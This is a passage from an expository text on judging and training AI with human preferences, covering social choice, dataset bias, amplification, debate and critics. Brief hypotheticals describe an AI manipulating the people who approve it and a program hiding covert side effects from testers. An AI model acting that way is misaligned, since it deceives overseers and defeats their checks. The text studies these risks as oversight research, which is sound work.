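So far we have assumed that judges would prefer the better output if they saw it clearly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that a preference contains too little information to represent what people value, because it ranks two options but leaves out the reasons. In their account, people first evaluate options by standards such as honesty or helpfulness, then weigh those standards against one another where they can, and only then decide.

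Suppose two judges prefer the same note to a noisy neighbour, one because it is kind and the other because it is short. They would disagree about a note that is kind and long, so we can't predict from their votes alone which new notes each of them would like.

Preferences also change. If they change because people learn more, we could aim for what people would prefer if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, because preferences can also adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, and then it isn't clear which preferences should count. The flattery experiments show this problem on a small scale. Flattering replies made people more certain they were right, and the same people then rated those replies highly.

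Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead meet standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. We could then criticise a popular answer for failing to do what a good adviser should. But people would also have to agree about the role, which is harder than collecting their votes.

Their objection still allows preferences to count as evidence. They accept that in narrow contexts, such as planning a trip or solving homework problems, people often know how to trade one value off against another. They also note that judges in AI training usually answer a limited question, such as how well a response follows instructions, and that their answers can be a reasonable guide within that context. A win rate on travel plans can therefore be good evidence of the plans' quality, even if preference isn't what makes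 a plan good. It is much weaker evidence about which assistant should advise someone for years.

### What changes when an AI model is the judge?

An AI judge is cheap enough to use for thousands of comparisons, so chance error can become very small. But its systematic errors remain, and using the same model for every judgment repeats them throughout the results.

How often AI judges agree with people varies by task. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of questions about software code, reports that a panel of AI judges agreed with a human panel on 88.2% of preferences between systems. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.725. Agreement was much weaker on the legal documents, where GPT-5.4's ordering of the three quality levels had an average correlation of 0.375 with the lawyers' ordering, compared with 0.611 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. These correlations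 are rough because each task has only three levels to order.

High agreement with human judges doesn't make an AI judge accurate. An AI judge that perfectly copied the judges in the opening example would also choose the less accurate assistant.

AI judges can also favor longer answers. In *AudioJudge* (2025), they tended to choose the longer of two spoken answers that had received equal ratings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the AI judges' rankings, and of up to 3 places in longer conversations. But in *DeepRepoQA*, length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between AI and human scores.

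An agreement figure also depends on which pairs are in the test. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines AI judges that compare answers about images. These judges tend to favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. Their accuracy was above 65% when this tendency was misleading in 32% of the pairs, but only slightly better than guessing when it was misleading in half of them. A company that wants to replace its human judges should therefore test the AI judge on many pairs where the longer or more detailed answer is worse.

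## What if the judges disagree?

Judges can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose assistant A gives short answers and assistant B explains every step. The explanations slightly annoy 60% of users, but the other 40% can't follow an answer without them. On a scale from 0 to 10, the benefit to each group is:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 6 | 5 |
| 40% of users | 1 | 9 |
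| Average | 4.0 | 6.6 |

If the judges are a fair sample of users and always pick the assistant that is better for them, A wins 60% of comparisons. B still benefits users more on average, because the minority gains 8 points from B while the majority loses only 1.

Taking this average assumes that a point of benefit is worth the same to everyone. If we divided the minority's scores by 10, every judge would still make the same choices, but A would have the higher average. B has the higher average only if each minority user gains more than 1.5 times what each majority user loses, and we can't tell from the votes whether they do. Asking people how much they would pay doesn't settle this either, because a poor student may offer little for an answer that matters a great deal to them.

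Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a similar case. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money.

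### What does a single fitted score measure?

The company's data doesn't record each judge's income. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the data. They prove that Bradley–Terry scores fitted to such data still put the responses in Borda order.

Let p(a, c) be the share of all judges who prefer response a to response c. Fitting the scores s means minimising

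L = − the sum, over all ordered pairs of different responses a and c, of p(a, c) × log σ(s(a) − s(c))

where σ is the logistic function. If we raise s(a) slightly, L changes at the rate

the sum, over all other responses c, of σ(s(a) − s(c)) − p(a, c)

At the best fit this rate is zero, since otherwise we could improve the fit by moving s(a). The win rates that the scores predict for a therefore have the same total as its actual win rates. We can add a's comparison with itself, which contributes one half to each total. The predicted total is then f(s(a)), where

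f(t) = the sum, over all responses c, of σ(t − s(c))

The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, so one response scores higher than another exactly when its actual win rates add up to more. The scores therefore rank the responses in Borda order.

The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that each response has a separate score. Halpern and colleagues trace its central equation to Zermelo, who published it in 1929.

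The Borda order can differ from the order of average benefit even when a majority agrees with the average-benefit order on every pair. In the earlier example of five people and three colours, suppose the three who favour blue value it at 10, red at 1 and green at 0. The other two value red at 2, green at 1 and blue at 0. Blue has the highest average benefit, 6 against 1.4 for red, and most people prefer it to each of the other colours. Red still has the highest Borda score, so training would favour red.

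The two orders do agree if, across judges, each response's benefit varies around its average independently and in the same way. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because opinions differ far more about the grant than about most other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

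They also show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile in the judges' own rankings, so a response that one judge loves counts no more than one that another judge only slightly prefers to the rest. This hurts the low-income students, but it stops a few people with extreme views from controlling the outcome.

Judges can also exploit the rule. If two of the three people who favour blue falsely claim to prefer green to red, red's Borda score falls from 70% to 50%, and blue wins with 60%.

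Hidden context can also come from the instructions that judges receive. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some judges had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained one scoring model on each part and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4%, and the one trained on both 25%. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers.

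One remedy is to have the scoring model predict a range of possible scores for each response, with a wide range indicating that the judges disagree. Ranking responses by the low end of the range reduced one such model's preference for harmful answers from 32% to 13%, without making it worse at recognising helpful ones. The experiment tested only the scoring models, so it doesn't show how much safer a chatbot trained with them would be.

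### How much benefit can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage in the worst case. The distortion of a method is the largest possible value, over all populations of users, of

average benefit of the best available policy / average benefit of the policy the method chooses

A distortion of 1 would be perfect. The judges follow the same model as in the earlier comparison of the lottery with the Borda winner, with values from 0 to 1, except that k, the number that multiplies differences in value, is written β. The judges are a random sample of users, and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

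Randomness in people's choices helps here, because people choose less consistently when their preference is weak. In the opening example, if people with a one-point preference for A chose it only 73% of the time, while the minority almost always chose B, A's win rate would fall to 44% and B would win.

But the logistic curve flattens for large differences, so this works only up to a point. Suppose β is 4.6, so that 1% of the time a user picks the worst possible response over the best. A difference in value of 0.1 moves the probability about 11 percentage points away from one half, but a difference ten times as large moves it only 49 points. Many weak preferences can therefore cancel out a few strong ones.

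For example, suppose 18.7% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining users value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Votes then split evenly between any two responses. A's average benefit is 0.187 and every other response's is 0.081, but no number of votes would show that A is better.

Gölz and colleagues use this kind of population to prove that, with one comparison per user and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

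(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With β at 4.6, this bound is about 2.34. Nash learning, which trains a policy towards the maximal lottery, achieves it exactly. The resulting policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other available policy, including the one with the highest average benefit, so its own average benefit can't be lower than that policy's by more than this factor.

Ordinary preference training, which fits one score and then maximises it, has weaker guarantees. For large β, the bounds are:

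| Conditions | Ordinary preference training | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can give any response | Between about β and β²/4 | About β/2 |
| The policy must stay close to the original model | Can grow exponentially with β | About β/2 |
| As above, but the responses in a pair aren't drawn independently | No limit | About β/2 |

The second row describes the usual practice. Suppose judges almost always compare responses A and B with a third response, C, and rarely with each other. Suppose also that 96% of users value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 4% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. With β at 4.6, A beats C 4.4% of the time and B beats C 4.9% of the time, so B gets a higher score than A.

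This would be harmless if the policy could answer C. But if the original model almost never gave that answer, the trained model can't give it either. Training then pushes it towards B, even though A is worth nearly five times as much on average and would beat B in 69% of direct comparisons. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares responses with those the policy can give.

Gölz and colleagues apply the same analysis to Chatbot Arena, which also fits a single score to each model. Its top model could in theory be far less useful on average than another ranked model, especially since the site shows new and highly ranked models more often. These are worst cases, though, so they are weak evidence of how much benefit real users lose. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) criticises Nash learning for a similar focus on the worst case. Nash learning prepares the policy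 for an adversarial opponent, which may be the wrong goal for training a text generator.

### What do the social choice axioms demand?

Training on several people's preferences always combines them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every such training objective is implicitly a rule for making collective decisions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want developers to choose that rule openly, using social choice theory, which studies how groups can make decisions from individual preferences.

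In one proposal, each member of a jury ranks the same responses, a stated voting rule combines the rankings, and the model trains on the result. In another, a model learns to predict how people with different characteristics would rate each response. The developer then simulates a representative population and combines its predicted ratings. The second proposal needs fewer human judgments, but it can misrepresent people whose views the model predicts badly.

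We might want a voting rule to turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank each pair of options using only people's preferences between those two. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all three conditions. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual lesson is to relax the last one.

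Every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies an exception, random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but it can impose one person's unusual taste on everyone.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test preference training against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires the method to rank one response above another whenever everyone prefers the first. Pairwise majority consistency requires the method to choose the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the scoring model can produce it.

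Ordinary training can break both when a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose two features describe four responses:

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Two thirds of the judges like detail and like warmth three times as much. The others want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. Every judge prefers D to C, the first group for its warmth and the second for its brevity. But when we fit Bradley–Terry scores to all their choices, a point of detail adds about 0.33 to a policy's score and a point of warmth adds about 0.21. D then scores about −0.001 and C scores 0, so C ranks higher.

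The fit gets the unanimous preference wrong because C and D are nearly identical. Changing the weights enough to put them in the right order would barely improve the fit on that pair and would worsen it on the pairs with large differences. The result also violates majority consistency, since the majority's order is A, B, D, C. If each response could have its own score, this training would always satisfy Pareto optimality.

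Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that the scoring model can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. They present this as theory and don't claim that it trains better chatbots.

Later work examines whether the problem comes from the model or the data. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that more flexible scoring models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks, can still violate Pareto optimality. They show that weighted sums satisfy it on an idealised dataset, where the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equal in size, but majority consistency can still fail there.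 *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) keeps the data unchanged and imposes the axioms as constraints on the scores. To break cycles, its method discards some majority preferences but never unanimous ones.

Pareto optimality is hard to reject, at least when everyone has understood the responses. Majority consistency is much more debatable because, in the opening example, it requires ranking A above B no matter how much the minority suffers.

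Hollender and Kraiczy think the axioms suit training on written principles better than training on votes. When principles such as helpfulness and honesty serve as the voters, there are only a few of them, and they may well all give the same ranking of a pair, which a thousand people will rarely do.

### Whose preferences do the datasets contain?

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains feedback from 1,500 English-speaking people, including samples that match the UK and US censuses. It focuses on controversial and value-laden topics, and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can compare groups. But *PLURAL* (2026), a later dataset, points out that PRISM includes only nine people from India, nine from Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe. With nine people, the margin of error on the share who favour an assistant is about 33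 percentage points.

The choice of judges can change which policy wins. Suppose policy A wins 65% of comparisons against policy B with American judges and 40% with Indian ones. A study with 300 Americans and nine Indians, each making the same number of comparisons, would give A a 64% win rate. Equal numbers from each country would give 52.5%. Weighting the countries by population, with India about four times the size of the US, would give 45%, so B would win.

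*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries. Their preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading language models. The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons.

That study also found that the usual way of collecting comparisons misses much of the disagreement, because the responses are too alike. If both responses to a question about family duties recommend independence, someone who values obedience to parents can't express that view by choosing between them. The researchers therefore changed how they generated the responses. Likewise, a close vote between two similar assistants may hide that neither suits a large group of users.

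These datasets probably overstate how much people disagree about everyday requests. The instructions for Community Alignment, for example, asked participants to discuss something that was important to them or reflected their values. Even cultural questions don't always divide people. *CARE* (2025), which collected preferences on culturally specific topics in several languages, reports consistently high agreement across its cultural categories.

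### What should a developer do about disagreement?

The simplest response is to report a separate win rate for each group. In the opening example, a developer would see that A wins every comparison with one group and loses every comparison with the other, which can't be seen from the pooled figure of 60%. This requires enough judgments from each group, and the developer has to know which differences to record. A company that never asked about income couldn't have found the problem with the Pell Grant this way.

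If only one assistant can be released, the developer could weight the groups. Weighting them by their share of the users corrects for an unrepresentative sample. Giving a group extra weight because it has more at stake, however, abandons the principle that everyone's vote counts equally. In the opening example, B wins once each minority vote counts for more than 1.5 majority votes, so the choice of weights determines the winner.

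Another option is to protect the group that fares worst. A gives its worst-off group a benefit of 1 and B gives its worst-off group 5, so this rule chooses B. The rule needs scores that are comparable between groups, because win rates alone would produce a tie: each assistant loses every comparison judged by one of the groups. It can also let a tiny group overrule everyone else for a small gain.

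*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* proposes a milder form of protection, a version of Nash learning that accounts for variation in outcomes as well as their average. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that ordinary Nash learning guarantees average benefit for the whole population but not for any group within it. Training a separate policy for each group doesn't fully solve this, because someone can be both a student and a parent but can receive only one policy.

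Letting users choose gives the best result in the opening example. If everyone picks the assistant that suits them, the average benefit is 7.2, compared with 6.6 if everyone gets B. The developer doesn't have to compare benefits between people or decide who belongs to which group. *PALMs* (2026) describes a less personal version, with a separate model trained on each country's preferences, but every country has both people who want short answers and people who need explanations.

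Conitzer and colleagues compare using separate systems to friends splitting up between two restaurants. They warn that separate systems can divide people unnecessarily and may conflict with each other, and that a government may need a single system for all its citizens. Choice also works badly when people prefer the worse output. Someone in a dispute with a neighbour may well pick the assistant that flatters them, and the neighbour has no say in the choice.

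When a choice mainly affects the individual user, as with the length of an answer, a setting that users can change seems better than any voting rule. When one policy has to serve everyone, the developer should publish each group's results alongside the pooled win rate, and find out how much worse off the winning policy would leave the group that preferred another before releasing it.

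## Can people compare policies whose outputs they cannot check?

Suppose assistants A and B each write a 200-step proof of the same theorem. A's proof is correct. B's contains one false step but is easier to read. The judge has time to check 20 steps of each proof, picked at random, so there is a 10% chance of finding the mistake. A judge who finds it prefers A, and otherwise prefers the more readable proof 60% of the time. A's win rate is then

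0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46

so the wrong proof ranks higher. If the judge could check 100 steps, A would win 70% of the time, and with time for all 200 it would always win.

When judges cannot check an output, their present preference differs from their informed preference, the one they would have with more knowledge and time. If judges overlook an error in a short answer, an expert can usually find it and show how far apart the two preferences are. For a very long proof or a million-line program, there may be no expert who can do this.

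Adding judges helps only if they share what they find. If ten judges each check a different 20 steps, one of them will find the mistake in B. But if they vote without conferring, the other nine still tend to prefer B. B wins 48% of these votes, A wins 27%, and the rest are ties. If the judge who found the mistake shows it to the others, A wins.

Programs can be harder to divide up than proofs. If one part of a program outputs distances in feet and another treats them as metres, each part may look fine to the person checking it, but the program still fails.

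### How much does the judge need to know?

In *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano considers an AI system that picks the action its operator would think best "upon reflection". Judging an entire future would take extreme reflection, since we would first have to settle what kind of society we want. He thinks judging a single action would take much less. The evaluator needs to know everything the AI system knows, "and nothing more".

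He gives the example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. With enough reflection, we could find out which one. But to train a system to choose well, we only need to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the system's evidence and the time it has to think.

Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in the left box. A judge with the same evidence will prefer a policy that opens the left box, even when the diamond turns out to be in the right one. A judge without the evidence can't tell this policy from one that picks at random. A judge who has looked inside both boxes will sometimes reward a lucky guess, but will still prefer the informed policy in the long run, with a win rate of 60% against random picking. So a judge doesn't need to know more than the system, though knowing more does no harm. But a judge comparing two policies needs to know what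 both of them know.

Christiano hopes that other AI systems can give the judge this knowledge. People must then be able to carry out the reflection in practice, for example by working with existing systems for a week. He calls it a big open question whether that would inform the judge well enough.

### What would ideal reflection look like?

Christiano describes an ideal without this time limit in *Implementing our considered judgment*. A person has a few days to answer a question, using any tools they like, plus an oracle J that instantly answers any other question. Let R(J) stand for the answers the person gives with J's help. J is the person's considered judgment if

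J = R(J)

which means that further reflection, even with J's help, leaves every answer unchanged. At least one such J exists, provided its answers can be random.

For example, to find out whether White can win a chess game, the person asks J about each position that White could move to. If J is right about those positions, the person will be right about the original one. A person could also check a proof of any length by asking about one step at a time. If they could reliably tell which of two answers is better, they could find the best of many by dividing the answers into two groups, asking J for the best in each, and comparing those two.

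But the equation can have bad solutions. Chess positions can repeat, so the answer about position P might depend only on position Q, and the answer about Q only on P. In that case, "White wins" and "White loses" both satisfy the equation. Christiano also imagines an answer that acts like a virus, causing anyone who reads it to give the same answer to whatever question they are considering. He is optimistic that people could catch such failures by examining their own reasoning in great detail.

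He also concedes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be no better than the child's immediate reaction. Adults know to ask how they should approach a question, which may be enough to make the process work for them. If it isn't, the ideal judge could be confidently wrong too.

To approximate J, Christiano suggests training a program to predict the person's answers and using it as the oracle. The program would answer alone 99% of the time. The rest of the time, the person would also answer a training question with the program's help, and the program would learn from the result. Christiano would draw the training questions from the kind that come up in real use. If they were chosen at random, nearly all would be meaningless strings, and a program could do well on them while getting every real question wrong.

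### Whose beliefs should decide?

Even a well-informed judge may disagree with an AI system about what will happen. Suppose a plan is worth +10 if it works and −10 if it fails. The system estimates a 90% chance that it will work, which gives an expected benefit of 8. People estimate a 20% chance, which gives an expected loss of 6, and there is no time to find out who is right.

In *Policy Alignment*, Abram Demski points out that a system that combines people's values with its own beliefs would carry out the plan, while one that uses both their values and their beliefs would not. He argues for the second system because people want a helper to do what they would prefer it to do.

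Rohin Shah objects that an AI system that knew the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket for him, even if he didn't know that it knew them and would rather it didn't buy it. Demski replies that this depends on whether Shah has reason to trust the system about lottery tickets. If he does, he will approve of a policy of buying tickets when the system is confident. Otherwise, he has no reason to want this ticket.

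In Demski's reply, a judge can approve of a policy without checking each output, but the judge still needs grounds for trust. A judge can build a record of how often a system predicts lottery draws correctly, but can't do the same for proofs that nobody can follow. Success on short proofs may be a poor guide to success on long ones.

Demski also notes that we can't separate people's beliefs from their values by looking only at their choices. Suppose two judges prefer a building plan that ignores floods, one because she thinks floods are unlikely and the other because he doesn't care about flood damage. Evidence that a flood is coming would change only the first judge's preference. We therefore can't work out people's informed preferences just from the choices they make now.

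### Amplification

Christiano's example of amplification, in *Capability amplification*, gives us 20 seconds to answer "Which is more water-soluble, table salt or table sugar?" Policy A answers only "I don't know", but we can still use it as follows:

1. Ask how to quantify solubility. A says to measure how much dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.
2. Ask how much salt dissolves in a litre of water. A says 360 grams.
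3. Ask the same about sugar. A says 2 kilograms.
4. Compare the amounts and answer that sugar is about six times more soluble.

The amplified policy, A⁺, returns the answer we reach in this way before time runs out. A couldn't give this answer directly, although it supplied all the facts. More elaborate versions let copies of A consult further copies, run programs and share a large memory.

A⁺ is too slow for everyday use, so Christiano would use it to help train a faster policy, then amplify that policy and repeat. An amplified policy could also act as a judge, with a person comparing two long proofs by asking many copies of A about individual steps.

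### What can amplification never reach?

A policy is reachable from a starting policy if a chain of policies connects them, where amplifying each policy gives a result at least as good as the next. Christiano starts from the trivial policy, which does nothing. Ideally, every policy we can run efficiently would be reachable from it.

A chain of improvements needs a transitive ordering. Win rates can form cycles, so a company that kept switching to a policy that beat its current one could end up back at its original policy. Dominance prevents this when the judge is consistent on each input.

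Reachability also has to be transitive: if B is reachable from A and C from B, then C must be reachable from A. Christiano's definition guarantees this because two chains can be joined. Rohin Shah considers a simpler definition, in which a policy is reachable from A if amplifying A repeatedly produces something that dominates it. Reachability isn't transitive under that definition because, as Chris Leong pointed out, a lower-ranked policy may yield a better result when amplified than a higher-ranked one.

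We can describe the limits of amplification with an obstruction, which is a division of policies into two groups, 𝓛 and 𝓗, such that no policy in 𝓛 can be amplified into one at least as good as a policy in 𝓗. An obstruction exists whenever some policy is unreachable from the starting policy. We can construct one by putting the starting policy and everything reachable from it in 𝓛, and everything else in 𝓗. If amplifying a policy in 𝓛 gave something at least as good as a policy in 𝓗, the policy in 𝓗 would be reachable and would belong in 𝓛.

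Christiano's example is a secret function f that exists only in one person's brain. You give the person a string of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and they tell you whether f is 0 or 1 for that string. The values are random, so you can't infer f for one string from its values for others. Each round of amplification lasts N seconds.

Let 𝓛 be the set of policies we could run with a table of f for strings of up to N digits. That table also lets us imitate anything the person does within N seconds, so amplifying a policy in 𝓛 gives another policy in 𝓛. A policy that can compute f for even one string of N + 1 digits can be outside 𝓛, in which case repeated amplification from within 𝓛 never reaches it. If each round lasts one day, N is 86,400.

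If f is random noise, losing it doesn't matter. If f contains detailed information about human values, Christiano thinks the loss is tolerable, because a system could still keep people in control and avoid obvious disasters while it learned more. The loss is worst if f contains information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a policy without that information could be outcompeted by one that has it.

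It is harder to settle whether people who have never encountered calculus could write a textbook on general relativity if each worked for only one day. Perhaps none of them could learn the theory in that time. They would then have to explain it correctly without any one of them understanding it. Christiano says this sounds like a hard problem.

### Do good parts make a good whole?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, argues that such a group could be dangerous even if everyone in it meant well. He adapts the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who speaks only English but follows written rules for responding to Chinese. The room as a whole might understand Chinese, but the person inside couldn't use the room to order the food they like. Similarly, good people could operate the parts of a computer without knowing what it was doing, and their goodness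 wouldn't affect the result.

Yudkowsky imagines workers who can learn algebra in a day but not calculus. He doesn't see how they could invent an advanced method of training neural networks unless they were blindly carrying out some larger program, and they couldn't tell whether that program was using the method for good or ill. If a much smarter system were trained to win their approval, he would expect it to manipulate them.

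Christiano replies that he never argued that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He thinks misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever gets the most approval. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing any, and repeat. He agrees that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful search without realising it, and that the method has failed if they do. He thinks the disagreement is about how far thinking can be broken into parts, which he wants to test on simple, concrete tasks.

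Yudkowsky's counterexample refutes the claim that checking the parts is always enough, but Christiano doesn't make that claim. He still has to show that people can recognise a harmful combination when none of them understands the whole. The program that mixes feet and metres is a small example of this problem, although catching that error only requires someone to check the units where the two parts meet.

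Yudkowsky also describes a problem with judging programs by testing them. Suppose two programs solve a Rubik's Cube, but one also manipulates the computer's memory so that it sends out mobile phone signals. A judge who only watches them solve cubes will rate them equally. It is easy to check that a program does what we asked, but much harder to check that it does nothing else. Christiano would use an overseer that is smarter than the system and has some access to its reasoning, and would separately search for situations where the system behaves badly. He considers both hard.

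### Can a policy help to judge itself?

A judge who needs help checking outputs may have to ask one of the policies being compared, if it is the best assistant available. Suppose A and B each make a mistake in 20% of their proofs, independently. When A checks the proofs, it finds 80% of B's mistakes but only 10% of its own, because whatever caused a mistake usually also causes A to miss it. If A finds a mistake in only one of the two proofs, the judge prefers the other, and otherwise the judge tosses a coin. A then wins 57% of comparisons, even though B is equally accurate.

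Letting both policies check both proofs removes this advantage if B is just as likely to miss mistakes in its own work. It doesn't help with mistakes that both policies miss, which may be common if the two learned from similar data.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who had help from the model they were evaluating. In one experiment, 192 participants chose between two answers to difficult questions outside their expertise. They could talk to a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

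In another experiment, participants researched the model's long answers online, and some also received the model's advice on how to check its claims. Participants with and without this advice became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

These results also cast doubt on a 2022 finding by Bowman and colleagues that people talking to a language model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the factual questions and found that people who continued beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may simply have answered on their own when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't.

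Someone who answers from their own knowledge when they can, and copies the model otherwise, can seem to be good at judging the model's answers. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, for a score of 55%. The model scores 70%, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. With this strategy, the person scores 82% without ever judging whether the model is right. The advantage over the model alone disappears on outputs where people have no knowledge to contribute.

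### Does debate help?

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Each system is meant to expose mistakes in the other's argument that the judge would otherwise miss.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people as judges. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the technology. The judges lacked expertise, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. For some judges, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each defending one statement in three short turns. Other judges questioned one AI consultant, who had to defend an assigned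 statement whether or not it was true.

| Judges | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | Consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

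Debate clearly helped people, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. People who read a debate also started ten points lower than those who questioned a consultant and finished only nine points higher, so the evidence that debate is better than a single consultant is weaker than the improvement alone suggests.

Weighted voting gave people the highest accuracy. Discussion after the debate barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. The judges had read the same arguments and probably had little new to tell each other, though sharing findings is essential when one judge has found a decisive error. Their confidence was more useful. Accuracy was 61.3% across all debate judgments and 75.0% when judges were at least 85% confident, though they were that confident in only 28% of judgments.

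Results for AI judges were mixed. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the drop for Gemma was too large for chance to explain. Most of these judges already had the right answer before the debate, so a convincing argument for the false statement could do more harm than good.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people more than a consultant did, this time on disputed factual claims, but its results were more favourable to AI judges. People were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 were right 78.5% of the time. The benefit of debate was largest for people with mainstream beliefs, who may have needed the least correction.

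### When is a critic useful?

A consultant who must defend a false answer half the time is a weak baseline for debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer one, in which a strong model wrote its own solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model also said whether it agreed and why. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The judges could see everything but were worse than the strong model at solving the problems.

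The researchers measured the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 65% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything scores 65% on accuracy but only 39% on macro-F1.

| Task | Strong model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
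| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap in problem-solving ability, but only one of them benefited. Elasky and colleagues conclude that two other conditions matter. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less when it had a critic. Because the study covers only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

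When critics helped, they did so mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. A good critic can point to an input that makes a program fail, and running the program on that input is far easier than verifying the whole program. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

For someone comparing two long programs, this suggests asking a critic for specific failures that can be tested. The critic should first be tested on programs with known faults, to confirm that it finds them better than the judge does. But the experiments used tasks with definite right answers and had no human judges. It is unclear whether critics would help as much with a business plan, where a claimed flaw may be as hard to check as the plan itself.

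### Earlier experiments

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, arguing that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Most early tests used questions about a long text. As Carro and colleagues recount, short debates didn't help in 2022 when judges had limited access to the text. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than a consultant when the debaters could read the text and the judge couldn't. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read it, so some of the gain came from debaters quoting useful passages. In other 2024 tests without hidden information, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

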